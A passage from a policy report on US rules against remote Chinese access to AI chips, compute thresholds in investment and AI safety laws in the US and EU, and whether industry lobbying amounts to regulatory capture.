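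Chinese companies could also divide their own demand among unconnected operators. This would hamper training, where chips must constantly exchange results, but would matter much less for running finished models, since each site can answer users' requests separately. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to shift toward training models at home and running them overseas, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news digest from AIAIAI.FYI.

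### Existing services, five countries and foundries

Data centers that already supplied significant computing power to companies based in embargoed countries or Macau have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license. If they continue without one after February 17, 2027, they "face future export restrictions" from BIS, a serious penalty for a business that has to keep buying new chips. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect had until December 21, 2026 to arrive, under certain conditions.

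The rule also contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data-center deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Operators can respond that BIS had told them for more than a decade that the EAR did not cover the sale of computing capacity. This disagreement could affect investigations into past sales, whatever BIS does with the threshold.

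The second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

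Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license if the parties meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while its Malaysian competitor must apply. A separate control on serving Chinese customers still applies, so the American company would need a license to rent them more than the threshold.

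The rule's third part concerns chip factories. Under the due diligence rule of January 2025, factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. In April 2026, BIS (2026) postponed the cutoff for "authorized" chip designers by more than eight months. The November rule tightened the requirements for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, removing some ways of overcoming the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in certain places.

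BIS links this change to designers in destinations, now including Singapore, that need a license for advanced chips. A small Singaporean designer without approval may therefore have fewer ways to get an ordinary network chip made than in October. That is the opposite of the relief SIA sought in 2025.

### Lobbying a rule written elsewhere

BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

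If the attribution is literal, lobbying through BIS's technical advisory committees and docket probably affected the rule's main choices less than usual, because both depend on the agency's staff to turn industry's advice into regulatory text. The Treasury has different priorities. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the suspension of the affiliates rule and the extension of the trade truce with China, so a company seeking changes might now do better to argue from trade policy than from chip design details.

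The press release may also exaggerate the division of labor. The rule amends complicated provisions on foundries and list entries that BIS staff know best, and it names two BIS officials as contacts for questions. The attribution may have been partly political. Before publication, The Information suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics, which would have given the department a reason to claim authorship. BIS credited others instead, perhaps to show that the White House stood behind the rule or to avoid responsibility for the result.

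Lobbying reports for the last quarter of 2026, due on January 20, 2027, may include new entries for the Treasury. These would show that companies had redirected their efforts there, but not whether they contacted the department before or after the rule came out.

### First reactions and what lawyers want to contest

The most visible early reactions came from law firms and market analysts, while trade associations have until January 19, 2027 to file comments. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Because that figure includes postponed contracts, it overstates the permanent loss if BIS approves many licenses. It still suggests that operators took the rule seriously well before their 90 days ran out.

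Morrison Foerster named the threshold and the way operators must add up computing power as key issues for comment. It also advised operators with several sites to assess whether those sites count as linked, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Companies that separate it will be reorganizing their networks around a definition that BIS may still revise.

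BIS's record suggests that commenters are more likely to change the aggregation rules than to raise the threshold. After the 2022 rule, BIS clarified formulas and classifications but refused most requests to cover fewer products. Operators could ask for a test of when sites are linked, or for a rule on whether to combine customers. Either would make compliance easier without requiring BIS to give up the policy. A higher threshold would increase what Chinese companies could rent, so BIS has an obvious security reason to refuse it.

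Comments are also unlikely to help existing services in time. The comment period closes 29 days before those services need a license, and BIS took about nine months to answer the comments on its 2022 rule. An operator that needs relief sooner has to apply for a license, ask BIS for guidance or seek a private meeting.

### Why closing the gap took almost four years

Between the comment on the 2022 rule and the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips abroad for most commercial purposes. Operators earned revenue from these rentals, and chip companies sold hardware to the operators. Such a delay can be worth more to industry than an amended clause.

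Slow and divided government is at least as plausible an explanation for the delay as successful industry lobbying. BIS had to overcome its own legal opinions and find a way to regulate foreign operators. The 2024 proposal depended partly on an order that the next president revoked, and the Senate let the first remote access bill lapse. Lobbyists can sometimes keep an issue off an agency's agenda, but remote access stayed on BIS's agenda from 2023.

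The scandal at Nvidia may explain why the delay ended when it did, but it is less likely to explain the rule's content. Megaspeed, the data-center company at the center of the scandal, had made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, according to reports cited by Johnson. Officials could hardly have written a 132-page rule in the few days after Jensen Huang's resignation, and both Wiley and The Information called the rule "long-awaited".

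Publicly known industry requests explain little of the tightening. The rule puts duties on data centers, although SIIA wanted them to fall on customers, and it requires new licenses in important Asian markets. But some provisions favor particular companies. American cloud companies can supply their own data centers in five countries more easily than local rivals can, and the exemption for recommender systems protects some of the computing power that Chinese retailers and social media companies rent. Officials published neither a draft nor a list of requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies asked for these provisions or officials chose them to limit the economic cost.

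## Comparison cases: compute thresholds in investment and AI safety rules

Several rules in fields close to chip controls set thresholds based on the number of operations used to train an AI model. The thresholds appeared in public drafts, so outsiders can check whether they later changed. The US Treasury used them for investment in Chinese AI companies, BIS for safety reporting, the European Commission for general-purpose models, and legislators in California and New York for the largest developers.

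After the 2022 chip rule, commenters won workable definitions from BIS but little reduction in scope. The compute thresholds in investment and AI safety rules are a strict test of that pattern because moving one changes who must comply and almost nothing else. These thresholds are set by the total number of operations used to train a model, however long the training takes, while the limits in ECCN 3A090 apply to how fast a chip works.

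### What a tenfold change means for a training run

Drafters usually move these thresholds by factors of ten, which look small when written as exponents. At 16 bits, Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 990 trillion operations per second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they achieve 40 percent of their peak, each H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and a run of 10^25 operations takes

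10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million. A developer with 10,000 H100s would finish in 29 days.

| Training operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 6,900 | $14,000 | 10 | 7 hours |
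| 10^23 | 69,000 | $140,000 | 100 | 3 days |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.4 million | 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million | 10,000 | 290 days |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million | 100,000 | 8 years |

The costs cover one successful run and leave out staff, data and failed experiments. Newer chips need fewer hours and prices vary a good deal, so the table is more useful for comparing costs than for estimating them. A change in the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 matters to a university laboratory, while a change from 10^25 to 10^26 matters only to companies that can pay for thousands of chips.

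### The Treasury's rule on investment in China

In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to ban some American investments in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology and AI, and to require notice of others. The order was mainly meant to limit the benefits that come with American money, such as managerial help and introductions to other investors. It also required public comment, so the Treasury sought comments before issuing a final rule, which BIS usually avoids doing. The Treasury issued an advance notice on the day of the order and received 60 letters. In June 2024 it released a full draft, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2024), and received more than 40. It issued the final rule under the same title that October, with replies to the comments, and the rule took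 effect on January 2, 2025. The law firm WilmerHale (2024) published a line-by-line comparison of the draft and final texts.

In its advance notice, the Treasury proposed to identify worrying AI systems by their end use. Some commenters, whom the Treasury did not name, helped to widen the rule by recommending that it also cover the most advanced models, defined by technical measures. The Treasury then added compute thresholds to the draft.

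The Treasury's draft proposed alternative compute thresholds for three purposes. The threshold for a ban on investing in a developer would be 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 operations. For a ban covering models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it would be 10^23 or 10^24. For the duty to notify the government, it would be 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25.

Trade associations pushed for a high compute threshold in the investment rule. The National Foreign Trade Council (2024) recommended that the restrictions target systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, to match Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety. *USCBC Comments Regarding the Proposed Rule Pertaining to US Investments* (2024), from the US-China Business Council, a group of more than 270 companies that do business in China, makes the same recommendation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Comments Outbound Investment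 NPRM Treasury* (2024) asks the Treasury to align the rule with other security policies on AI, or at least explain its figures.

The alignment argument was weaker than it sounded. The AI safety order used 10^26 to decide which American developers had to report to their own government, whereas the Treasury was deciding which Chinese developers Americans should help to finance. The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for biological models. The Chamber mentioned this, but the other two associations cited only 10^26, which suited their members. Following the order consistently would have required the Treasury to choose the stricter of its two options for biological models.

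In the final rule, the Treasury set thresholds of 10^25 for the general ban, 10^24 for the ban on biological models and 10^23 for notification. It said the two ban thresholds captured a number of models from China, including biological ones, whose scale and capability had implications for national security. It chose the notification threshold based on the number of publicly known Chinese models covered. These explanations partly answered the Chamber's request for a rationale, although the Treasury did not list the models.

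The three choices vary in how strong they are as evidence of commenters' influence. On the ban, the Treasury clearly refused commenters, since it rejected 10^26 after offering that option itself and hearing several of them ask for it. For biological models, it chose the looser option, which one commenter had recommended, but with only two options the match could easily be chance. For notification, it chose the strictest of three options and wrote that no commenter had stated a preference among them. The associations had argued for 10^26, which was not an option for notification, so they gave officials no reason to prefer 10^25 to 10^23.

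The choice of 10^25 over 10^24 mattered almost at once. DeepSeek reported its V3 model in December 2024, a week before the rule took effect. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 4 × 10^24 operations on the assumptions used above. On compute alone, the final rule allowed an American to invest in a developer of such a model and notify the Treasury afterwards. The strictest draft option would have banned the investment. The associations' preferred threshold would have made no difference in this case.

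Associations had much more success changing the wording. The draft covered loans that gave an American lender the right to "make management decisions" at a Chinese company. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether this included the ordinary conditions that banks attach to loans. The Chamber proposed limiting the clause to loans with "financial or governance rights characteristic of an equity investment", such as a share of profits or the right to appoint directors. The final rule contains that phrase and both examples. The Chamber had taken its wording from the rules on foreign investment into the United States, which the Treasury also administers, so officials were accepting language they already used. Otherwise, the match would be the strongest evidence of influence that a comment file can provide.

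Another of the Chamber's suggestions seems to have influenced the final rule. The draft covered new ventures in China that an American "intended" to move into a restricted technology, and the Chamber asked the Treasury to distinguish a business plan from "a stray thought". In the final rule, the Treasury replaced intent with "plans" and named business plans as evidence of them. The draft's options for exempting passive investors in a fund also included a ceiling of $1 million. SIA called that too low and suggested $20 million or more. The Treasury raised the ceiling to $2 million and also exempted investors who had a contractual promise that the fund would not use their money for restricted deals.

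The US-China Business Council asked for a way to re-evaluate the compute thresholds as technology advances. The final rule provides for periodic reviews, but this was not a lobbying success because the draft already provided for them.

Some of the filings shared arguments and wording. SIA, the Chamber and the US-China Business Council all objected that the definition of an AI system would catch companies that merely use AI, and all three gave the example of firms that want to appear "AI-driven". SIA and the Chamber did so in nearly identical sentences. The National Foreign Trade Council and the US-China Business Council proposed almost the same definition of a joint venture. As in the 2023 chip preamble, "several commenters" may therefore refer to one drafting effort. The Treasury partly addressed the complaint about AI users by exempting companies that adapt someone else's model strictly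 for internal, non-commercial purposes, with exceptions for sensitive uses such as surveillance.

SIA and the US-China Business Council preferred technical criteria to tests of intent, because an investor may not be able to tell how a young company intends its product to be used. The Treasury kept both kinds of test. Compute thresholds remove the need to determine intent only for models trained with the most compute. If a Chinese developer has trained a model with 10^24 operations, the investor must still find out whether the developer designed it exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, because that determines whether the investment is banned or only requires notice to the Treasury.

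The Treasury conceded very little on scope. It refused to exempt medical robots from the notification duty or to limit chip notifications to chips that BIS controls. It also rejected a licensing system for AI investments, which it expected to take a great deal of staff time and produce few approvals. One commenter who wanted stricter rules asked for a ban on investing in the computing clusters that train the most advanced models, and the Treasury said it would consider something similar in a future update.

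Congress has since reopened the rule through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense bill. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the act gives the program an explicit basis in statute but changes nothing immediately. According to White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*, the Treasury has 450 days to write new regulations, which puts the deadline in mid-March 2027. Until then, the existing rules and their thresholds stay in force, as Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) explains.

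The Act adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the covered sectors, and Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela to the covered countries, according to Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025). It also creates a process for requesting advisory opinions, which the Chamber had sought in 2024, and an exception for ordinary business transactions. Companies again gained procedure and clarity while the scope of the rules grew. The Act leaves the technical limits to the Treasury, whose new regulations will give associations another chance to contest the compute figures.

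### The 2024 proposal on reporting large training runs

In September BIS proposed its own threshold in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a company would report every quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a cluster that had connections of at least 300 gigabits per second and could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. The reports would cover development work, cybersecurity and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, according to BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

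A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision contains about 100,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak, it would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. Any company able to train a covered model in about a month would therefore have had to report to BIS, even if the company had not yet decided to train one.

Opponents in industry and Congress objected mainly to the legal basis of the BIS reporting proposal, not to its compute threshold. BIS took the threshold, 10^26, from the AI safety order, and associations had urged the same figure on the Treasury a month earlier. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* identifies the legal basis as mainly the AI safety order and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industrial production for national defense. Critics doubted that Congress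 had meant that law to support a standing duty to report on commercial software. Quarterly reports about future plans would also have put commercially sensitive information in government files.

BIS never finalized the rule, or its proposal for cloud providers, after Trump revoked the AI safety order in January 2025. The comments probably weren't the cause, because the Republican platform had already promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, two months before BIS proposed the rule. The outcome still favored large firms, since the rule would have applied only to the few companies with enough money for a training run of 10^26 operations.

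The episode also undermined the associations' argument for aligning the two thresholds. If the Treasury had tied its investment ban to the safety order, the ban would have used a threshold from a revoked order within three weeks of taking effect.

### The European Union's two lines

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its better-known compute threshold at 10^25 operations. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Legislators wrote the figure into the Act, though a developer may try to rebut the presumption and the Commission may amend the threshold. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy had argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on such models. The Act imposed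 binding duties anyway, and its threshold is one-tenth of the American reporting threshold.

The Act did not say how much computing makes a model "general-purpose." That classification determines who must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, among other basic duties. From April 22 to May 22, 2025, the Commission consulted on a preliminary proposal to presume that a model was general-purpose above 10^22 operations if it could generate text or images. The guidelines it issued on July 18 raised the figure to 10^23.

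A billion-parameter model shows what the change did. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, the word fragments that a model reads. With a billion parameters and five trillion tokens, that is

6 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^22 operations.

The draft would have covered this model, but the final guidelines generally do not. Training it would have cost about $42,000 at the prices assumed above. Raising the threshold favored small developers and research groups. It did nothing for companies that train models costing tens of millions of dollars, because those models were far over both the draft and final thresholds.

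The correction has a plausible technical reason. A recital in the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as significantly general. The Commission wrote that developers typically use roughly 10^23 operations to train a model of that size. By the same rule of thumb, 10^22 operations would be enough to train such a model on only about 1.7 trillion tokens, a modest amount by 2025, while 10^23 would be enough for 17 trillion. Commenters may well have pointed this out, but the guidelines contain no replies to individual submissions, so nobody can trace the tenfold rise to an association the way one can trace the Chamber's loan clause.

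Companies that modify an existing model also received a usable threshold. They take on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few businesses that adapt a large model come close to that.

Industry's most public demand that summer came in early July, when more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule on August 2, 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers to follow a year later. Again, officials changed the technical definition but kept the policy, although in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses.

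### California and New York turn to money

State legislators kept the existing threshold for the number of operations and added financial tests. California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state's Attorney General sue over severe harms. Its sponsors were safety and advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the youth organization Encode Justice.

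The first draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models with similar performance. Startups and their investors objected that they could not know in advance whether the performance clause would cover them, and that a fixed operation count would cover smaller companies as computing became cheaper. Wiener dropped the performance clause and limited coverage to models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

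The $100 million cost condition could eventually have mattered more than the operations count. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, so it costs $100 million when a chip-hour costs about $1.44. Below that price, a run could pass 10^26 operations and still not be covered by the bill. At 72 cents, the effective threshold would be 2 × 10^26 operations. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can reach a fixed operations count, but the cost condition would still exclude those that spend less than $100 million on a run.

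Meta, Google, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several technology associations still opposed the bill. Wiener also accepted amendments in August that removed a proposed new state agency and narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Taken literally, his objection was that the threshold covered too little, the opposite of what startups had argued.

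In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill about transparency. In the July text, the main duties applied to every developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and these developers would have had to hire independent auditors from 2030. In September the legislature dropped the audits and reserved the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. Smaller developers above 10^26 operations still have to publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Newsom signed the bill a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

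The revenue test probably addressed the concerns of startups and their investors more than those of the large companies that dominate the technology associations, since those companies all have revenue well above $500 million. The associations gained more from the removal of the audits. Some, including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, opposed the bill to the end, while the AI developer Anthropic endorsed it. An expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto advised lawmakers to combine compute thresholds with other measures, so the revenue test also had support from outside industry.

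New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Technology groups pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, while safety groups pressed her to sign it.

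New York's governor signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it, which it did in 2026. The revised law follows California's in using a threshold of 10^26 operations and a $500 million revenue test. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The legislature also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

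This is the largest change between a published text and its final version in any of these cases, and the least documented. A New York governor negotiates such changes privately with legislative leaders, and no official has to respond to public comments. Industry's campaign is an obvious explanation. It included a political fund, backed partly by Andreessen Horowitz, that had announced it would oppose the congressional run of Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor. But Hochul presented the rewrite as a way to match California, and President Trump had just signed an executive order attacking state AI laws, which gave her a reason to avoid acting alone. Matching California also suited developers who wanted one set of rules.

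### The thresholds side by side

| Rule | Draft | Who contested it, and how | Final | Official reason | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury ban on investment | 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 | The National Foreign Trade Council and US-China Business Council asked for 10^26 | 10^25 | Covers Chinese models with security implications | In force; new regulations due by March 2027 |
| Treasury ban, biological data | 10^23 or 10^24 | One commenter asked for 10^24, another for notification only | 10^24 | Same | Same |
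| Treasury notification | 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 | The Chamber asked for a rationale; one commenter wanted 10^26 | 10^23 | Number of known Chinese models covered | Same |
| BIS reporting proposal | 10^26, or a cluster of 10^20 per second | Critics attacked the legal basis more than the figure | None | None given | Never made final |
| EU general-purpose models | 10^22 | Developers and others, in a one-month consultation | 10^23 | Typical for a billion-parameter model | In effect since August 2025 |
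| EU systemic risk | 10^25, in the Act | Three governments opposed binding duties in 2023 | 10^25 | Presumed sign of high-impact capabilities | In effect since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, or similar performance | Startups, investors, large developers and associations | 10^26 and $100 million in training cost | Veto: ignored smaller models | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Associations opposed the bill | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Heavier duties for larger developers | In force |
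| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 and $100 million in computing cost | Technology groups sought a veto | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Consistency with California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Only the EU consultation produced a higher number than the one in the draft. In the other cases, the operations count did not change, the government chose a number from its own list, or the whole rule did not survive. Performance limits in the chip rules were similarly hard to change, though there are few cases and the institutions differ. Legislators were easier to influence than agencies, but they responded by adding conditions.

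Adding a revenue test to a compute threshold can only shrink the group a law covers, because a developer has to meet both conditions. Suppose a startup has raised $2 billion, has no sales and spends $140 million on a training run of 10^26 operations. It would have been covered by the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, but it falls below the revenue threshold in the final version. The revenue test therefore favors well-funded newcomers with low sales. A company the size of Google gains nothing from the test, but it benefits from the lower penalties in New York and the lack of an audit requirement in California.

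Revenue also has little to do with a model's capability, which compute thresholds are usually meant to track. The argument for a revenue test is that a company with large sales can afford compliance staff. That is a sound way to divide costs, but it lets developers with less revenue train the same kind of model under lighter rules. Whether the number of training operations still tracks capability is a separate question.

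Several of these figures can be revised without a new law. The Treasury must periodically reassess its thresholds, the European Commission can change its guidelines and adjust the 10^25 threshold, and California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the definitions in SB 53 need updating. These reviews attract far less attention than bills, and associations with permanent staff can follow them more easily than startups or most safety groups can.

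## Regulatory capture and the design of future compute rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes a lasting shift in its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A trade association can get many of the changes it wants in a rule without capturing it, because some of its requests improve the rule and some changes have other causes. Economists and political scientists have long disputed where ordinary influence ends and capture begins. Their answers affect which safeguards future compute rules need.

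### From Stigler to a stricter test

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. They may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products or official support for their prices. Politicians supply these in return for votes and money, while the cost is spread over a public that barely notices. Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where railroads hauled freight too far for trucks to compete.

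Chip controls are a poor example of regulatory capture, since BIS imposed them on companies that did not want them. The closest example is the January 2025 due diligence rule, whose list of approved designers spares Nvidia and Apple a burden that small rivals bear. But nobody has shown that the approved companies asked for the list.

Later writers broadened the idea of capture. A 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, describes capture as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition seems too broad, because it implies that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce captured the Treasury when it supplied a clause about loans.

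Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture must do three things:

1. State the public interest that the regulation should serve, in a form that others can challenge with evidence.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

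The shift must also be consistent or repeated, so one bad clause does not qualify as capture. Tran and colleagues note Carpenter's warning that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences does not establish capture.

Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency, so the remedy is repeal or replacement. Under weak capture, lobbying reduces the good that regulation does, but the public still gains from having it, so the remedy is repair. Carpenter adds a form he calls corrosive capture, in which firms weaken a rule to save money rather than to shut out competitors. Lobbying on chips resembles corrosive capture much more than it resembles Stigler's example of truck limits.

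### Three cases under the strict test

| Case | Public interest | Shift towards industry and away from that interest | Intent and action by industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 revision of the chip rule | Keeping chips for training advanced AI from China | No, because BIS widened the controls | Yes, in the docket | Not met |
| January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China | Disputed | Towards industry, but whether away from the public interest is disputed | Yes, mainly by Nvidia | Undecidable |
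| 2026 rewrite of New York's RAISE Act | The legislature's own text of June 2025 | Yes: lower penalties and no ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes, an open campaign for a veto | Arguably met, in the weak form |

It is unclear whether the H200 rule is a case of regulatory capture, because export control law aims both to restrict China and to preserve American technology leadership, and the two sides disagree about whether the sales help or hurt those aims. Better evidence about Chinese chip production would help settle that disagreement, but more evidence about Jensen Huang's lobbying would not.

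Calling the RAISE Act a case of regulatory capture assumes that its first draft represented the public interest. Governor Hochul could answer that a single standard for California and New York also serves the public. One law also does not establish a pattern. The law still requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, so it is at most a case of weak capture.

Insiders allege that Commerce officials impeded investigations into chip smuggling. If true, this would be a clearer case of regulatory capture, because hardly anyone disputes that officials should enforce existing rules.

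### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about how companies influence AI policy. They spoke with congressional staff, academics, researchers at think tanks and advocacy groups, and a foundation's grantmakers in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Four interviews were with people from the European Union or the United Kingdom. The team defined regulatory capture, in terms close to the strict test, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence through an identifiable mechanism.

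| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards some problems and remedies and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research, supplying computing power, promoting sympathetic scholars |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones |
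| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical expertise and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping coverage that officials then read |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They feared weak rules, or none, much more than rules that shut out competitors, and only three interviews touched on competition. One expert dismissed the idea that regulation would be a barrier to entry for developers who already had to pay for "billion-dollar training runs". Another said that companies had tried to raise the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

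Two European interviewees said that the largest companies have more control over an association's decisions than other members. A third expert said that associations influence governments most by giving the impression of an industry consensus, because governments defer to it. That gives a firm like Nvidia a reason to work through the Semiconductor Industry Association even when it has better access on its own.

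The counts record which channels experts mentioned, not how much influence each had. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a prepared table of mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers, and they did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Still, flooding officials with information came up in only one interview. The most frequently mentioned channels mostly operate before there is a draft to comment on, or outside the docket.

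In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles published around large international AI events and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns with the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage favors summits and chief executives, so this method will miss a change to a technical note. It also finds evidence of attempts more readily than evidence of results, and the strict test for capture requires both.

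### Industry knowledge, incumbents and rival lobbies

Not every industry success is a loss for the public, because chip companies know things that officials do not. BIS learned from comments that it had accidentally restricted ordinary computer technology, and only someone familiar with factories was likely to spot the circular paperwork in the due diligence rule. Wei and colleagues accept that regulators need this help. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. An agency that kept industry at a distance would write worse rules, and companies would find the errors later, possibly without reporting them.

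Stigler's worry about incumbents also appears in the debate over thresholds. In October 2026 David Sacks, a venture investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill by the AI developer Anthropic that classed models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. By late November he was arguing that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of such rules more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

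Sacks's argument is sound for a rule that applies to everyone above an operations count. It is weaker against the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, which covers a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that spends $14 million on a run of 10^25 operations would fall outside it. His case is stronger where he says "eventually", because a successful startup may grow past those fixed dollar amounts.

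Companies, including Anthropic, also lobby for regulation. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only competitors face new costs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that federal law require embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with employee-like access. Anthropic, the company he runs, has already accepted them. He may well believe that they make AI safer, but the requirement would cost his rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. He also supports export controls, which benefit Anthropic as a buyer of advanced chips because Chinese developers cannot bid for them.

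Safety groups sometimes oppose the companies that talk about safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that when Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, advocates complained it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the text. Security officials argue for their own positions inside government, where no disclosure law applies to them. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those companies make against rules they dislike.

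### Ball's case against a single regulator

A more radical objection is that regulation itself gives lobbyists something to capture. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues from public choice economics, which studies officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with their own incentives. On this account, capture can happen without corruption, because regulators in a technical field deal repeatedly with the same companies, know less than those companies do, and come to defer to them.

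Ball is less concerned about AI companies than about teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and other groups whose work AI threatens. He thinks technology firms have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. A central regulator would give the threatened groups one place to press for limits, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review whatever an AI system produces.

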